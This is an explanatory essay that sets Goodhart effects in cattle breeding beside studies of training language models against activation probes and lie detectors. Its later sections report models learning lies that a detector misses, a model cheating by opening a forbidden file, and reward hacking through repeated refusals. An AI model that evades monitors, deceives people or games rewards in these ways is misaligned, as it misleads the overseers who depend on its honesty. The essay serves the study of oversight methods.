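Some Dutch farmers falsified records. In early 2018 the authorities found signs of fraud in the cattle register at 2,100 farms and blocked them from moving animals (NL Times, *Dutch dairy fraud case forces temporary ban on 2,100 cattle farms*). They suspected farmers of registering several calves to one cow, so that the real mothers appeared never to have calved. Cows that have not calved count as less polluting under the phosphate rules, so the false entries let a farm keep more animals. Prosecutors ordered twenty farmers to appear in court and fined more than 100 others between €700 and almost €24,000 (DutchNews, *Livestock farmers fined, face court over cow registration fraud*, 2020).

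These farmers were trying to get around a pollution limit and had no apparent interest in breeding scores. But registering a calf to the wrong mother also puts a false link in the pedigree, and an evaluation that uses the pedigree would credit the calf's yield to the wrong family. Comparing the DNA of the calf and its registered mother would expose most such entries, because a calf must share at least one allele with its mother at every marker.

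### Alleles that reach more than half of the offspring

The closest thing to an opponent inside the genome is a segregation distorter. An animal with two different alleles at a position normally passes each to half of its offspring, but a segregation distorter reaches more than half, for instance by disabling sperm that carry the other allele. The best-known examples are in fruit flies and mice. If an allele has a frequency of 10% and animals with one copy pass it to 70% of their offspring, its frequency will rise to 13.6% in the next generation, even if it benefits neither the animal nor the farmer.

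A distorter can therefore spread against the breeder's interest, but its advantage in inheritance is the same whether the breeder selects on DNA scores, on milk records or not at all.

### A deletion that raises milk yield and kills embryos

Some harmful alleles spread because of the breeder's own selection. In *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production*, Kadri, Sahana and colleagues (2014) scanned the DNA of 10,099 Nordic dairy bulls for positions linked to fertility. The strongest signal, on chromosome 12, led them to a deletion of about 660,000 DNA letters that removes four genes, including *RNASEH2B*, without which mouse embryos die.

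About 13% of Danish, 23% of Swedish and 32% of Finnish red cattle carried one copy of the deletion. None of the 3,095 Finnish and 1,312 Swedish cattle that the researchers checked had two copies. If the deletion were harmless, random mating would have produced about 80 such animals among the Finnish cattle alone. In records of more than three million inseminations, pregnancies failed about 5 percentage points more often by day 150 when a carrier bull was mated with daughters of another carrier bull.

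The researchers then found that carriers gave more milk, which probably explains why the deletion was so common. Suppose breeders are 1 + s times as likely to keep a carrier as a non-carrier, and every embryo with two copies dies. While the deletion is rare, two carriers seldom mate, so few embryos die and the deletion spreads. As it becomes common the deaths increase, and with random mating the share of live animals that carry it settles at

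c = 2s / (1 + 3s)

If s is 0.1, about 15% of the animals will be carriers. A share of 32% needs an s of about 0.31. If a breeder keeps the top 5% of animals, carriers need an average advantage of less than 0.15 standard deviations in the score to be chosen about 31% more often. Breeders select cows less strictly than bulls, so the real advantage would have to be larger. The breeds may also not have reached a balance, and Kadri and colleagues think that chance played some part.

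Other harmful alleles in cattle fit the same pattern. *A 0.5-Mbp deletion on bovine chromosome 23* identifies a deletion as a strong candidate for causing stillbirth in Nordic Red cattle. The deletion has no detectable benefit for production, and its carriers are less common. About 25% of Belgian Blue cattle carry a variant that makes them more muscular, but two copies cause a deformity called crooked tail syndrome, according to *Balancing Selection for Deleterious Alleles in Livestock*.

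Kadri and colleagues could not rule out that a different variant near the deletion causes the extra milk. They think the deletion itself is the more likely cause because of its size, but a small effect on protein yield remained after they accounted for the deletion. Selection for milk spreads the deletion either way, so the distinction matters little to the breeder.

A genomic score for milk would not reveal the problem, because embryos that die leave no milk records. The reference population therefore contains only animals with one copy or none. The score adds the same weight for every copy, so it would rate a calf with two copies highest, although no such calf is ever born. The markers inside the deletion gave impossible inheritance patterns, and standard quality checks would usually have removed them. The markers on either side identify the deletion almost perfectly, so the score could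 still include its benefit for milk. A separate fertility score can detect some of the harm, and breeders who know which animals are carriers can prevent the deaths by never mating two of them.

### What counts as an adversary

Cattle owners can be the kind of agent that Manheim and Garrabrant require, one whose goals differ from the regulator's. Preferential treatment resembles what they call the normal cobra effect, in which a reward leads an agent to change a cause that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant. Here the reward is the price of a highly rated cow, and the cause is the care she gets compared with her herd mates. Owners can also respond to the corrections. For example, the Canadian penalty begins when 30% of daughters come from embryo transfer, so an owner could keep the share just below that. But special care affects only the records used for training. It can distort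 the marker weights without changing the DNA to which the breeder applies them.

The Nordic Red deletion involved no agent with such goals. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant describe evolutionary selection as selection pressure in which each generation comes from the states selected in the previous one. That is enough to explain how the deletion spread. It arose by mutation, independently of any score, and breeders who wanted more milk then kept choosing its carriers. If they had selected only for fertility, the deletion would probably have stayed rare, and the cattle's DNA would not have changed to get around the new score. An owner who wanted to sell a cow, however, would then have had a reason to inflate her fertility records.

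## A toxicity probe used in two ways: to choose outputs and to steer gradients

How much training degrades a probe may depend on how the training uses the probe's score. Wehner and Fritz came close to testing this in October 2025 with two toxicity experiments. In one, they used a probe to choose among a model's answers, and in the other, they ran the gradient through the probe.

### Fitting the probes and testing them afterwards

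The researchers used Gemma-3-1B, a small open language model from Google with about a billion weights. They chose a version without alignment training because the version tuned to follow instructions hardly ever gave toxic answers. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public online comments. A separate classifier, which reads only text, scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

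This classifier also supplied the labels for the probes. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each answer and fitted a logistic regression to 500 labelled answers. They compared the layers and used layer 20 from then on because it gave the best AUC. The probe is therefore a proxy for the classifier's labels, which are themselves a proxy for what a human reader would find toxic.

After training, the researchers tested three sets of probes: the ones used in training, two held-out probes fitted on different answers, and two new probes fitted to the changed model. If only the training probes get worse, the damage is limited to those probes. If the held-out probes also get worse but the new ones do well, the activations still carry the information and only the old weights are out of date, as happens to marker weights without new records. If even the new probes do badly, refitting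 a linear probe at that layer won't solve the problem.

Held-out probes are a useful test only if they differ from the training probes. Ten probes fitted to the same task on different samples had rather different weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. A similarity of 1 means that two probes weight the activations in the same proportions, and 0 means that their weights are unrelated.

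### Choosing the best and worst of five answers

The preference experiment used 10,000 comments with five answers each. The researchers trained the model with DPO on 70% of the resulting pairs and kept the rest for validation and testing.

This is close to truncation selection, in which a breeder ranks the candidates and keeps those above a cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest is equally far below it, so the two answers in a pair differ by about 2.3 standard deviations in probe score. If the probe's score correlates at 0.7 with the actual toxicity of answers to the same comment, the expected difference in toxicity is only 1.6 standard deviations, and the gap between these two figures is the regressional shortfall.

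The selection pressure on the probe was mild. Wehner and Fritz chose all their pairs from answers the model gave before this training, so there was only one round of selection, whereas a cattle breeder who keeps the top 5% has a selection intensity of 2.06, then scores the offspring and selects again. Many pairs may also have contained no toxic answer. If every answer had a 23% chance of being toxic, the model's rate before training, 27% of the comments would have received five harmless answers.

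In a control condition, the text classifier rather than a probe chose the pairs. The table gives the share of toxic answers after training and the AUC of each set of probes.

| Who chose the pairs | Toxic answers | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (control) | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
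| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three conditions reduced toxicity, and the model predicted ordinary encyclopedia text about equally well in each. The classifier seems to have done slightly better than the probes, but it had an advantage because it both chose the pairs and judged the result. The rates also come from only 100 prompts, so chance would often produce a gap of three or four toxic answers. Even the drop from 23% to 14% is less than two standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent.

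### Probes that got worse without being a target

The probes stayed accurate when they were used to choose the pairs, and they lost the most accuracy in the control, where no probe was used in training. A probe can therefore become less accurate even when nothing is optimized against it, because training changes the network's weights, and so its activations, while the probe's own weights stay the same.

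Researchers therefore need a control. If they only measure a probe before and after training against it, they cannot tell ageing from a Goodhart effect. Muir's randomly mated population was such a control.

The probes behind the 0.770 figure were new, so their age does not explain it. Perhaps the trained model no longer separated toxic from harmless answers as clearly at layer 20. There may also have been too few toxic answers to train the probes on, since 500 answers at a rate of 11% would include only about 55. But the models trained on the probes' pairs gave toxic answers almost as rarely, and retrained probes worked well on them. The figure could also be noise.

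Wehner and Fritz hypothesize that preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, may preserve the features a probe reads when the probe has sorted the answers, because the answers then differ in those features. Pairs sorted by a text classifier would be less likely to have this effect. The experiment didn't test this. One difficulty is that the probes had learned toxicity from the same classifier's labels, so the classifier's pairs should also have differed in many of those features.

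Later work also found that probes can become less accurate as a model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes for four safety-related properties, such as harmful requests and the presence of personal data, to two language models, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models in twelve routine ways that did not involve the probes. Fine-tuning lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In about one case in seven, the AUC ended up below 0.70, which Duan treated as unusable. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, did almost no harm.

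How quickly a probe lost accuracy depended on what it detected. Across all updates, probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals. Some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled personal data, so it was partly related to what those probes detected. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy.

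*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that after a model was fine-tuned, linear probes became better at detecting its false answers on one set of questions and worse on another.

Compared with Duan's results, the held-out probes in the toxicity control did not do unusually badly, but the retrained probes did. A closer comparison also casts doubt on how typical the control was. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran preference training on two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, with a text-based judge sorting the answers by harmfulness. The original probes had an AUC of 0.87 before training, and 0.86 and 0.87 afterwards. In the first model, a score for harmful answers to test prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.25, so the probe still worked after a large change in behaviour. These were also single runs, and they tested a different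 property, but they suggest that preference training with a text judge need not weaken probes as much as it did in Gemma.

### Sending the gradient through the probe

The gradient experiment addressed a different situation, in which a developer might want a model to learn from unfiltered social media posts without becoming more toxic. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma to predict 10,000 toxic comments and added the fixed probe's toxicity estimate to the loss. When they used ten probes, they switched from one to the next during training.

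| Penalty added to the loss | Toxic answers | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic answers from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced that increase by only three points. A stronger penalty did not clearly help. In a separate test that used ten probes in turn, penalty weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 gave rates of 37%, 36%, 32% and 34%. The setting with a weight of 1 appears to be the same as in the main experiment, where the rate was 35%. If so, two runs of the same setting can differ by two points, which is most of the penalty's three-point effect.

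The damage to the probes was also small. The training probes had an AUC of 0.974 in the control, where they played no part in training, and 0.942 with one probe in the loss. In the latter case, retrained probes reached 0.973. We would expect this pattern if training had weakened the particular probe it used but a new probe could still detect toxicity. Wehner and Fritz speculate that the gradient allows the model to evade a specific probe directly.

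They also think that fine-tuning lowers the scores of toxic and harmless answers alike, and that a lower alarm threshold would restore much of the accuracy. AUC can't confirm this, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the answers. If every score fell by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but a monitor with the old threshold would miss more toxic answers. Breeders who report only correlations have a similar problem, because a correlation doesn't change when every prediction shifts by the same amount.

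### What the toxicity experiments leave open

The two experiments don't cleanly compare selection with gradient training because the training data also differed. In the selection experiment, the model learned from its own answers and became less toxic, while in the gradient experiment it learned from other people's toxic comments and became more toxic. Each condition was run with a single random seed, and Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy. Using ten probes to choose the pairs gave a held-out AUC of 0.994 instead of 0.938, but ten probes had no such advantage in the gradient experiment, so the improvement may be due to chance.

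Gemma-3-1B is also very small by current standards, and toxicity is easy to study because it is visible in the text. A text classifier could therefore label as many new answers as the researchers needed to retrain their probes. Such labels are harder to get for dishonesty, because an answer can look the same whether or not the model represents it as false. Wehner and Fritz also could not tell whether preference training had removed the model's toxic processing or only kept it from showing in the answers.

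### The same signal with and without the gradient

Wehner and Fritz cite other studies in which some probes lost accuracy when researchers trained models against them. Two papers from 2026 use larger models to examine how much this depends on the training method.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 14 billion weights by sending the gradient through probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. With fixed probes, the training penalty fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. When they refitted the probes after every update, harmful answers became much rarer, although many of the remaining answers were garbled or changed the subject. On a test of honesty under pressure, the score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and the answers stayed coherent.

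Harmfulness remained detectable after training, whichever kind of probe the training used. After training with refitted probes, new linear probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. This is consistent with the results from the retrained probes in the gradient experiment on Gemma.

Refitting a probe is easier than re-estimating marker weights, which requires new records from new animals. Libon and colleagues ran the same labelled texts through the updated model each time and fitted the probe to the new activations. The labels still apply because the texts do not change, but they could become a poor guide if the trained model's answers came to look very different from those texts.

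Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared the two uses more directly. They used the same harmfulness probe either as a reward, with no gradient passing through its score, or as part of the loss, with the gradient. As a reward, the probe kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 in a model trained without any harmfulness penalty. In the loss, its AUC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. The harmfulness runs used only one seed.

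The other experiment, run with three seeds, trained a model with 9 billion weights on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat by opening a file it had been told not to read. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it soon opened the file every time. Penalties based on the model's internals nearly eliminated the cheating, with or without the gradient. But after 150 updates, the original probe's accuracy (0.5 is chance) had dropped from 0.98 to 0.57 with the gradient and only to between 0.87 and 0.90 without it. Refitted probes scored 0.97 to 0.98 in both cases.

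These results are better evidence than the toxicity experiments that the gradient damages the original probe, because the signal and the task stayed the same. They also show that a probe can remain accurate while training goes wrong. When Fel and colleagues took their harmfulness reward from a frozen copy of the model and trained for much longer, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is closest to the extremal form, because training pushed the answers into a range where a low harmfulness score no longer went with a useful answer.

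## Lie detectors that help label training data, with honest or dishonest results

Developers can also use a probe during training to choose which answers people check. Developers of language models pay people to compare answers, and a labeller who doesn't know the facts may prefer a pleasant lie to an unwelcome truth. A developer could run a lie detector over the answers and send only the suspicious ones to an expert. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training a model this way can make it honest or teach it lies that the detector misses, depending on the training conditions.

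### A detector that only helps with the labels

The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, used commercial language models to write a dataset of about 65,000 examples called DolusChat. Each example gives an AI assistant some background facts, at least one of them awkward, followed by a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the fault and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the background facts, regardless of intent.

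The detector is a logistic regression on the activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fitted it to 5% of the examples, and it reached an AUC of 0.993. It flags answers that score above a chosen cut-off. A cut-off that flagged 0.1% of truthful answers (the false positive rate) caught about 68% of the lies (the true positive rate), and one that flagged 1% caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% of the lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. Every false alarm takes up an expert's time, so a developer has a financial reason to let some lies through.

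The researchers used the detector only to label the 90% of examples set aside for training. They used those labels to train a reward model, a version of the language model that scores answers, and then used its scores to train the final model with reinforcement learning. The detector reads a frozen copy of the original model, and no gradient passes through the detector, so the trained model can lower the detector's score only by writing different text. Breeders likewise hold the marker weights fixed while choosing parents.

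### Why an undetected lie still pays

No people labelled the answers. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers by giving each answer a reward. A truthful answer gets 1. A lie gets −1 if the detector flags it, because an expert will then see it, and 2 if the detector misses it, because the cheap labeller prefers it to the truth. A standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the rewards into choices:

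P(truth preferred) = e^R_truth / (e^R_truth + e^R_lie)

By this formula, a missed lie beats the truth about 73% of the time and a flagged lie about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the flagged lie, which doesn't fit the formula.)

Suppose a model lies without any idea of which lies the detector will miss. If the true positive rate is t, the average reward for a lie is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

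This is less than the reward for the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of the lies. The detectors in these experiments generally caught more than half, so a model that lied without knowing which lies would be caught would have earned less than an honest one. But Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best strategy under these rewards is to tell lies that the detector misses.

Breeders have no equivalent of this incentive. Selection for growth can harm sow survival, and selection for milk spread the Nordic Red deletion, but the harm came with something the breeder wanted. To match the rewards in this experiment, an index would have to give a calf extra points for carrying a genetic disease that the laboratory test missed.

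The simulated cheap labellers are also worse than real ones. They contribute only a preference for lies, whereas real labellers can tell a useful honest answer from a useless one. Cundy and Gleave note that this ability is the reason to employ real labellers, and that DolusChat has no measure of quality that could be used to simulate it.

Developers might still want the method because it makes better use of expert time. In one of the paper's calculations, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and the developer has enough expert time for about 18,000 checks. If the experts check answers at random, the average reward for a lie is about 1.5, so the model has an incentive to lie. If the developer uses the same number of checks to train a detector and review the answers it flags, the detector catches 80% of the lies and their average reward falls to −0.4. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't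 learn to evade the detector.

### Honest and dishonest models from the same labels

The researchers trained some models on these labels with DPO and others with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of on-policy reinforcement learning in which the current model writes eight answers to each prompt. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers to new prompts were deceptive. It agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

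The original Llama model gave deceptive answers to 22% of the prompts. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rates rose abruptly to above 85% once the lie detector's true positive rate fell below about 70 to 75%. With DPO, they rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. In an appendix, the GRPO threshold is nearer 60%, and Cundy and Gleave expect the exact value to depend on the dataset.

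A model that lied without regard to the 57% detector would get an average reward of 0.29, much less than the 1 it could get by telling the truth. The model that lied 93% of the time must therefore have learned which lies would pass, and almost all its answers scored below the cut-off used in labelling. Many of them still scored well above truthful answers, so a stricter cut-off could have caught them, but with more false alarms.

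The detector relied partly on phrasing, so Cundy and Gleave could write a false answer by hand that it scored as probably true. In the original data, phrasing correlated with truthfulness, much as a marker correlates with a nearby causal variant. A model that chooses its own phrasing can break that correlation, just as a breeder can break the marker's correlation with the variant by editing a marker that has no effect on the trait. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and it is close to the adversarial form because the rewards favoured answers that got past the detector.

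DPO's remaining lies look more like the regressional form of Goodhart's law. At a true positive rate of 82%, lies make up about 23% of the preferred answers, partly because the detector missed them and partly because the simulated experts sometimes chose wrongly. A model that copied this mixture would lie about 23% of the time, but the DPO model lied 15% of the time. It seems to have picked up some of the noise in its labels without learning much about which lies the detector misses.

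### Fresh answers as a source of variation

DPO learned from two answers to each prompt that other models had already written. Knowing which answer was better doesn't show which of their many differences mattered. GRPO sampled 150,000 new answers in roughly 290 batches, each written by the current version of the model. Eight answers to the same prompt differ in small ways, and their scores show which variations increase the reward. Those variations become more common in the next batch, which also contains new variations on them.

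DPO is like choosing once among calves already born, where the best available calf sets the limit. GRPO is more like mating the chosen animals and selecting again among their offspring, in which recombination and mutation produce new genetic combinations. Similarly, sampling during GRPO can produce lies that the detector misses, even if the original dataset contained none.

The comparison between the algorithms supports this explanation, but the researchers did not vary sampling alone. Both algorithms had the same labels, but they also differ in ways other than sampling. On-policy methods generally perform better than DPO anyway, though Cundy and Gleave point out that the usual gap is much smaller than the one they found.

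GRPO also depended on the reward model to recognise lies the detector missed, because it never used the detector directly. Of the 58,500 training examples, a detector with a true positive rate of 57% misses about 25,000 lies, while one with 95% misses about 2,900. With only 2,900 examples, a reward model cannot learn well what the missed lies have in common. Jannink's barley breeder had the same trouble estimating the effects of rare alleles, which reduced long-term gain. Here the poor estimate helps the developer, because the final model gets less guidance toward undetected lies.

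The researchers checked this with a stronger reward model that learned from the exact reward of each answer. It led to more deception, and GRPO produced honest models only when the detector's true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Lowering the true positive rate from 88% to 70% raised the share of missed lies that the stronger reward model recognised from about 35% to about 55%, but it raised the final model's deception rate from about 25% to about 90%. Selection over hundreds of batches may have amplified a modest difference in the reward model, but nobody has tested this.

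### Keeping the model close to an honest one

The KL penalty had a large effect when the detector was mediocre. With a true positive rate of about 70%, models trained with a penalty coefficient (β) below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90% of the time, and the deception rate fell toward zero as β increased. With a true positive rate of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

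The penalty works here because it keeps the trained model close to a reference model that was mostly truthful. The researchers had trained that reference model on the preferred answers. If it had often given dishonest answers, the same penalty would have preserved that dishonesty.

At the lowest settings, the answers also all came to follow one template. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because optimization had pushed the answers far from the texts used to fit the detector and the reward model.

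Cundy and Gleave recommend a lie detector with a true positive rate above 90%, an algorithm such as DPO that doesn't explore, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model, and monitors that aren't used for labelling. They doubt that the strong penalty is practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models now train with ever weaker penalties (lower values of β). It is hard to tell how far results from one dataset apply elsewhere, especially since the starting model had already had honesty training.

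### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the on-policy experiment on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights and six of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. With a fixed β, some models would drift further from their reference models than others, so the researchers adjusted β during training to keep this distance about the same for every model.

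In the experiment, undetected deception fell as models got larger. At a true positive rate of 99%, it was 34% for the Llama model with 1 billion weights and 14% for the one with 405 billion. This was not obvious in advance, because larger models give better detectors but also better reward models, which can learn more precisely which lies the cheap labeller prefers. The largest model had only one training run per setting, but the trend held without it. The trend was robust at true positive rates of 80% and above and weak at lower rates. In a variant where the models learned from their own answers and the detector caught only about 60% of lies, a model with 70 billion weights still gave deceptive answers to 78% of the prompts.

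Part of the improvement probably has little to do with the detector. Before any training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers to around 80% of prompts, because they often made up facts, while the largest did so on fewer than 20%. The KL penalty holds each model near its reference model, so models that start out more honest end up more honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated how much the final deception rate depended on the reference model's own deception and on the reward model's ability to pick out missed lies. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, they could not tell which effect was larger. This is a statistical comparison across finished runs, so a third factor could explain both effects.

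Even a 14% rate of undetected lies is high for a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data. The figure counts lies that got past one fixed cut-off, more lenient than the 99% setting, so the labelling detector would probably have flagged some of them. But the rate is probably high mainly because training favoured lies unlike those in the data, as it had in 2025.

The researchers also refitted the detector to the trained model's activations, using the same kind of labelled texts, but about as much deception went undetected. Refitting had helped in the gradient experiments because only the activations had moved away from the probe. Here the answers had changed, so a useful refit would need expert labels on the new kinds of lies.

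Results from a stricter judge also suggest that the 2025 deception rates were too low. The new instructions told GPT-4o to count misleading omissions as deception. For a model trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies, the measured deception rate was 57.5% under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person reviewed the 33 cases where the two judgements differed and agreed with the newer one in 28. GPT-4o is a proxy for human judgement, and training had apparently moved the model's answers toward the cases where GPT-4o was least accurate under the old instructions.

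### Detectors moved to new data

A developer who wants honest answers in a new setting may have no labelled lies from it and must train the detector on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on two substitutes, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, then used the detectors to label DolusChat. MASK is a benchmark of 1,000 examples in which the prompt pressures a model to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts is a set of 612 simple statements, half of them false.

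In a summary of the paper, Hollinsworth and colleagues give false positive rates for detectors set to catch 90% of the lies. The last two columns of the table below show the results of applying these rates to a hypothetical developer's 100,000 answers, 10,000 of them lies.

| Model and detector's training data | False positive rate | Truthful answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are lies |
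|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DolusChat | 0.3% | 270 | 97% |
| Llama, MASK | 3.7% | 3,330 | 73% |
| Llama, TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 12,600 | 42% |
| Qwen, DolusChat | 1.9% | 1,710 | 84% |
| Qwen, MASK | 43% to 67% | 38,700 to 60,300 | 19% to 13% |

The final models were about as honest with the transferred detectors as with the matching one, particularly at high true positive rates. Transfer mainly adds work for the experts, who with Qwen would have to read roughly half to two-thirds of all the answers. The comparison also holds the true positive rate constant, as measured on DolusChat. A developer without labelled lies from the new setting could not measure that rate there, and might unknowingly run a detector that misses far more than 10% of lies.

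Training the detector on answers written by other models had a similar effect. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers that the model with 8 billion weights had written itself. A detector trained on the model's own answers avoided most of these false positives.

These false alarms appeared before anyone had optimized against the detector, so they are not strictly a Goodhart effect. They are more like LIC's trouble with foreign DNA data. This poor transfer would become an extremal Goodhart failure if training itself moved the answers away from the data the detector was trained on.

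False alarms are more worrying in a version of the method that gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without asking an expert. In Cundy and Gleave's example, this saves 48,600 expert labels. But the reward model then learns something about the detector's quirks from false alarms, and one of their models trained this way at a true positive rate of 95% lied much more than the others. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this increase, even when the detector flagged about half of the truthful answers. They suggest that plainly honest answers still received higher rewards on average than doubtful ones, but they did not test this.

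The detectors may also have learned to recognize instructed deception rather than deception in general. To collect lies in the models' own words, the researchers usually instructed the model to deceive, but some lies came without any instruction. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies for the model with 8 billion weights and 2% for the one with 70 billion. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the uninstructed lies were subtle and several disclosed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. If the detector responds partly to the instruction, its accuracy on instructed lies is a poor guide to how well it would catch a model that deceives unprompted.

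DolusChat also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because the background facts always expose the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect a monitor that reads only the text to do better on this dataset than a probe on the activations. They want to test probes in settings where the text alone isn't enough to detect the lie.

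## Hallucination probes as a reward signal in reinforcement learning

Language models often state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. A developer could train a model to stop by rewarding accurate answers, but checking a long answer claim by claim is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, researchers at Goodfire had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro check a large sample of claims by web search, then fitted probes to imitate its verdicts. They used the probes' scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, whereas the lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiments only labelled data for a separate reward model.

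### Four probes fitted to checked claims

The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights that had already been trained to follow instructions. They used LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history that need long, detailed answers. Gemma wrote four answers to each question. Gemini picked out the checkable claims, such as names, dates and citations, and looked each one up twice. The researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of about 5 million claims, 65% were judged true, 23% were judged false and the rest were left undecided. An average answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them false.

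The researchers then showed Gemma each false claim and asked it to keep the claim, correct it or retract it. Gemma tried to correct 48% of them, but Gemini judged only 15% of the corrections successful. Gemma retracted 13%, and 69% of its retractions were sound.

Of the four probes trained on these labels, one marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The other two grade Gemma's response to a false claim, one for corrections and one for retractions. All four are small attention networks, which are more flexible than a logistic regression because they can give some words more weight than others. The probe for false claims reached an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data.

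Goodfire estimates that the probes' rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 in computing. Grading the same attempts with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about 90 times as much. This comparison omits the labels used to fit the probes, which would have cost roughly $58,000 at the same price per search request. With the labels included, Gemini would cost between five and six times as much as the probes for a single run. The saving grows if a developer reuses the probes.

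### From grades to rewards

In each round of training, the current model answers a batch of questions. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answers, and the probes flag claims they score as at least 70% likely to be false. The model being trained then writes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim, and the frozen copy processes these so that the correction or retraction probe can grade them.

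An illegible or overlong attempt earns −0.2. An attempt earns nothing if it is vague or mentions the grading set-up. The frozen Gemma judges these qualities by reading the text. Any other correction earns its probe score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers multiplied retraction scores by 0.65. They also subtracted a variable penalty λ from those scores beforehand, and adjusted it during training to keep retractions near 40% of the total:

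λ_new = λ_old + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 60% of the attempts are retractions, λ rises by 0.04 and the reward for retracting falls slightly. At first the model favoured retracting, the easy option. After 60 steps, it soundly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught, and it fixed fewer than 3%. By step 96, sound retractions had dropped to 21% and fixes had risen to 10%, presumably because of the penalty. At the end of training, after 360 steps, it soundly retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

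The probe's score enters training only as a number. In its simplest form, the update for an attempt y is

(R − b) ∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, R is the reward and b is the average reward of the 32 attempts. The gradient acts on the probability of the text, and the probe appears only inside R. The frozen copy also rules out rewards for changed activations, because the same text gets the same probe score throughout training.

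### What makes up the 58%

The researchers tested the trained model on 999 held-out questions about biography, medicine, law and citations. The probes still run during the test. When they flag a claim, the model writes 32 attempts at a response. The system finds the most common type of response among them, inserts the attempt of that type with the highest probe score, and lets the model continue its answer. Goodfire's headline figure, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, is for the trained model combined with this procedure. The table averages three training runs.

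| | False claims per answer | Reduction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with responses inserted | 9.6 | 45% |
| After counting repaired claims and damaged true ones | 7.4 | 58% |

A user who downloaded the trained model without the probes would get the 10% reduction. Most of the reduction comes from inserting the responses, because a model that has just corrected itself makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The researchers suggest that the inserted text makes the model more cautious, and that an early correction stops it from building on a mistake. The average number of claims per answer fell only from 63.6 to 59.1, so the model did not simply make fewer claims.

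Inserted responses also help a model without this training. Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* gives a 24.9% reduction in false claims from inserted responses alone in the original Gemma. Counting repairs and damage as well, the original model with the probes and inserted responses made about 31% fewer false claims, so training added about 27 points. Only a point or two of those 27 came from writing 32 attempts instead of one.

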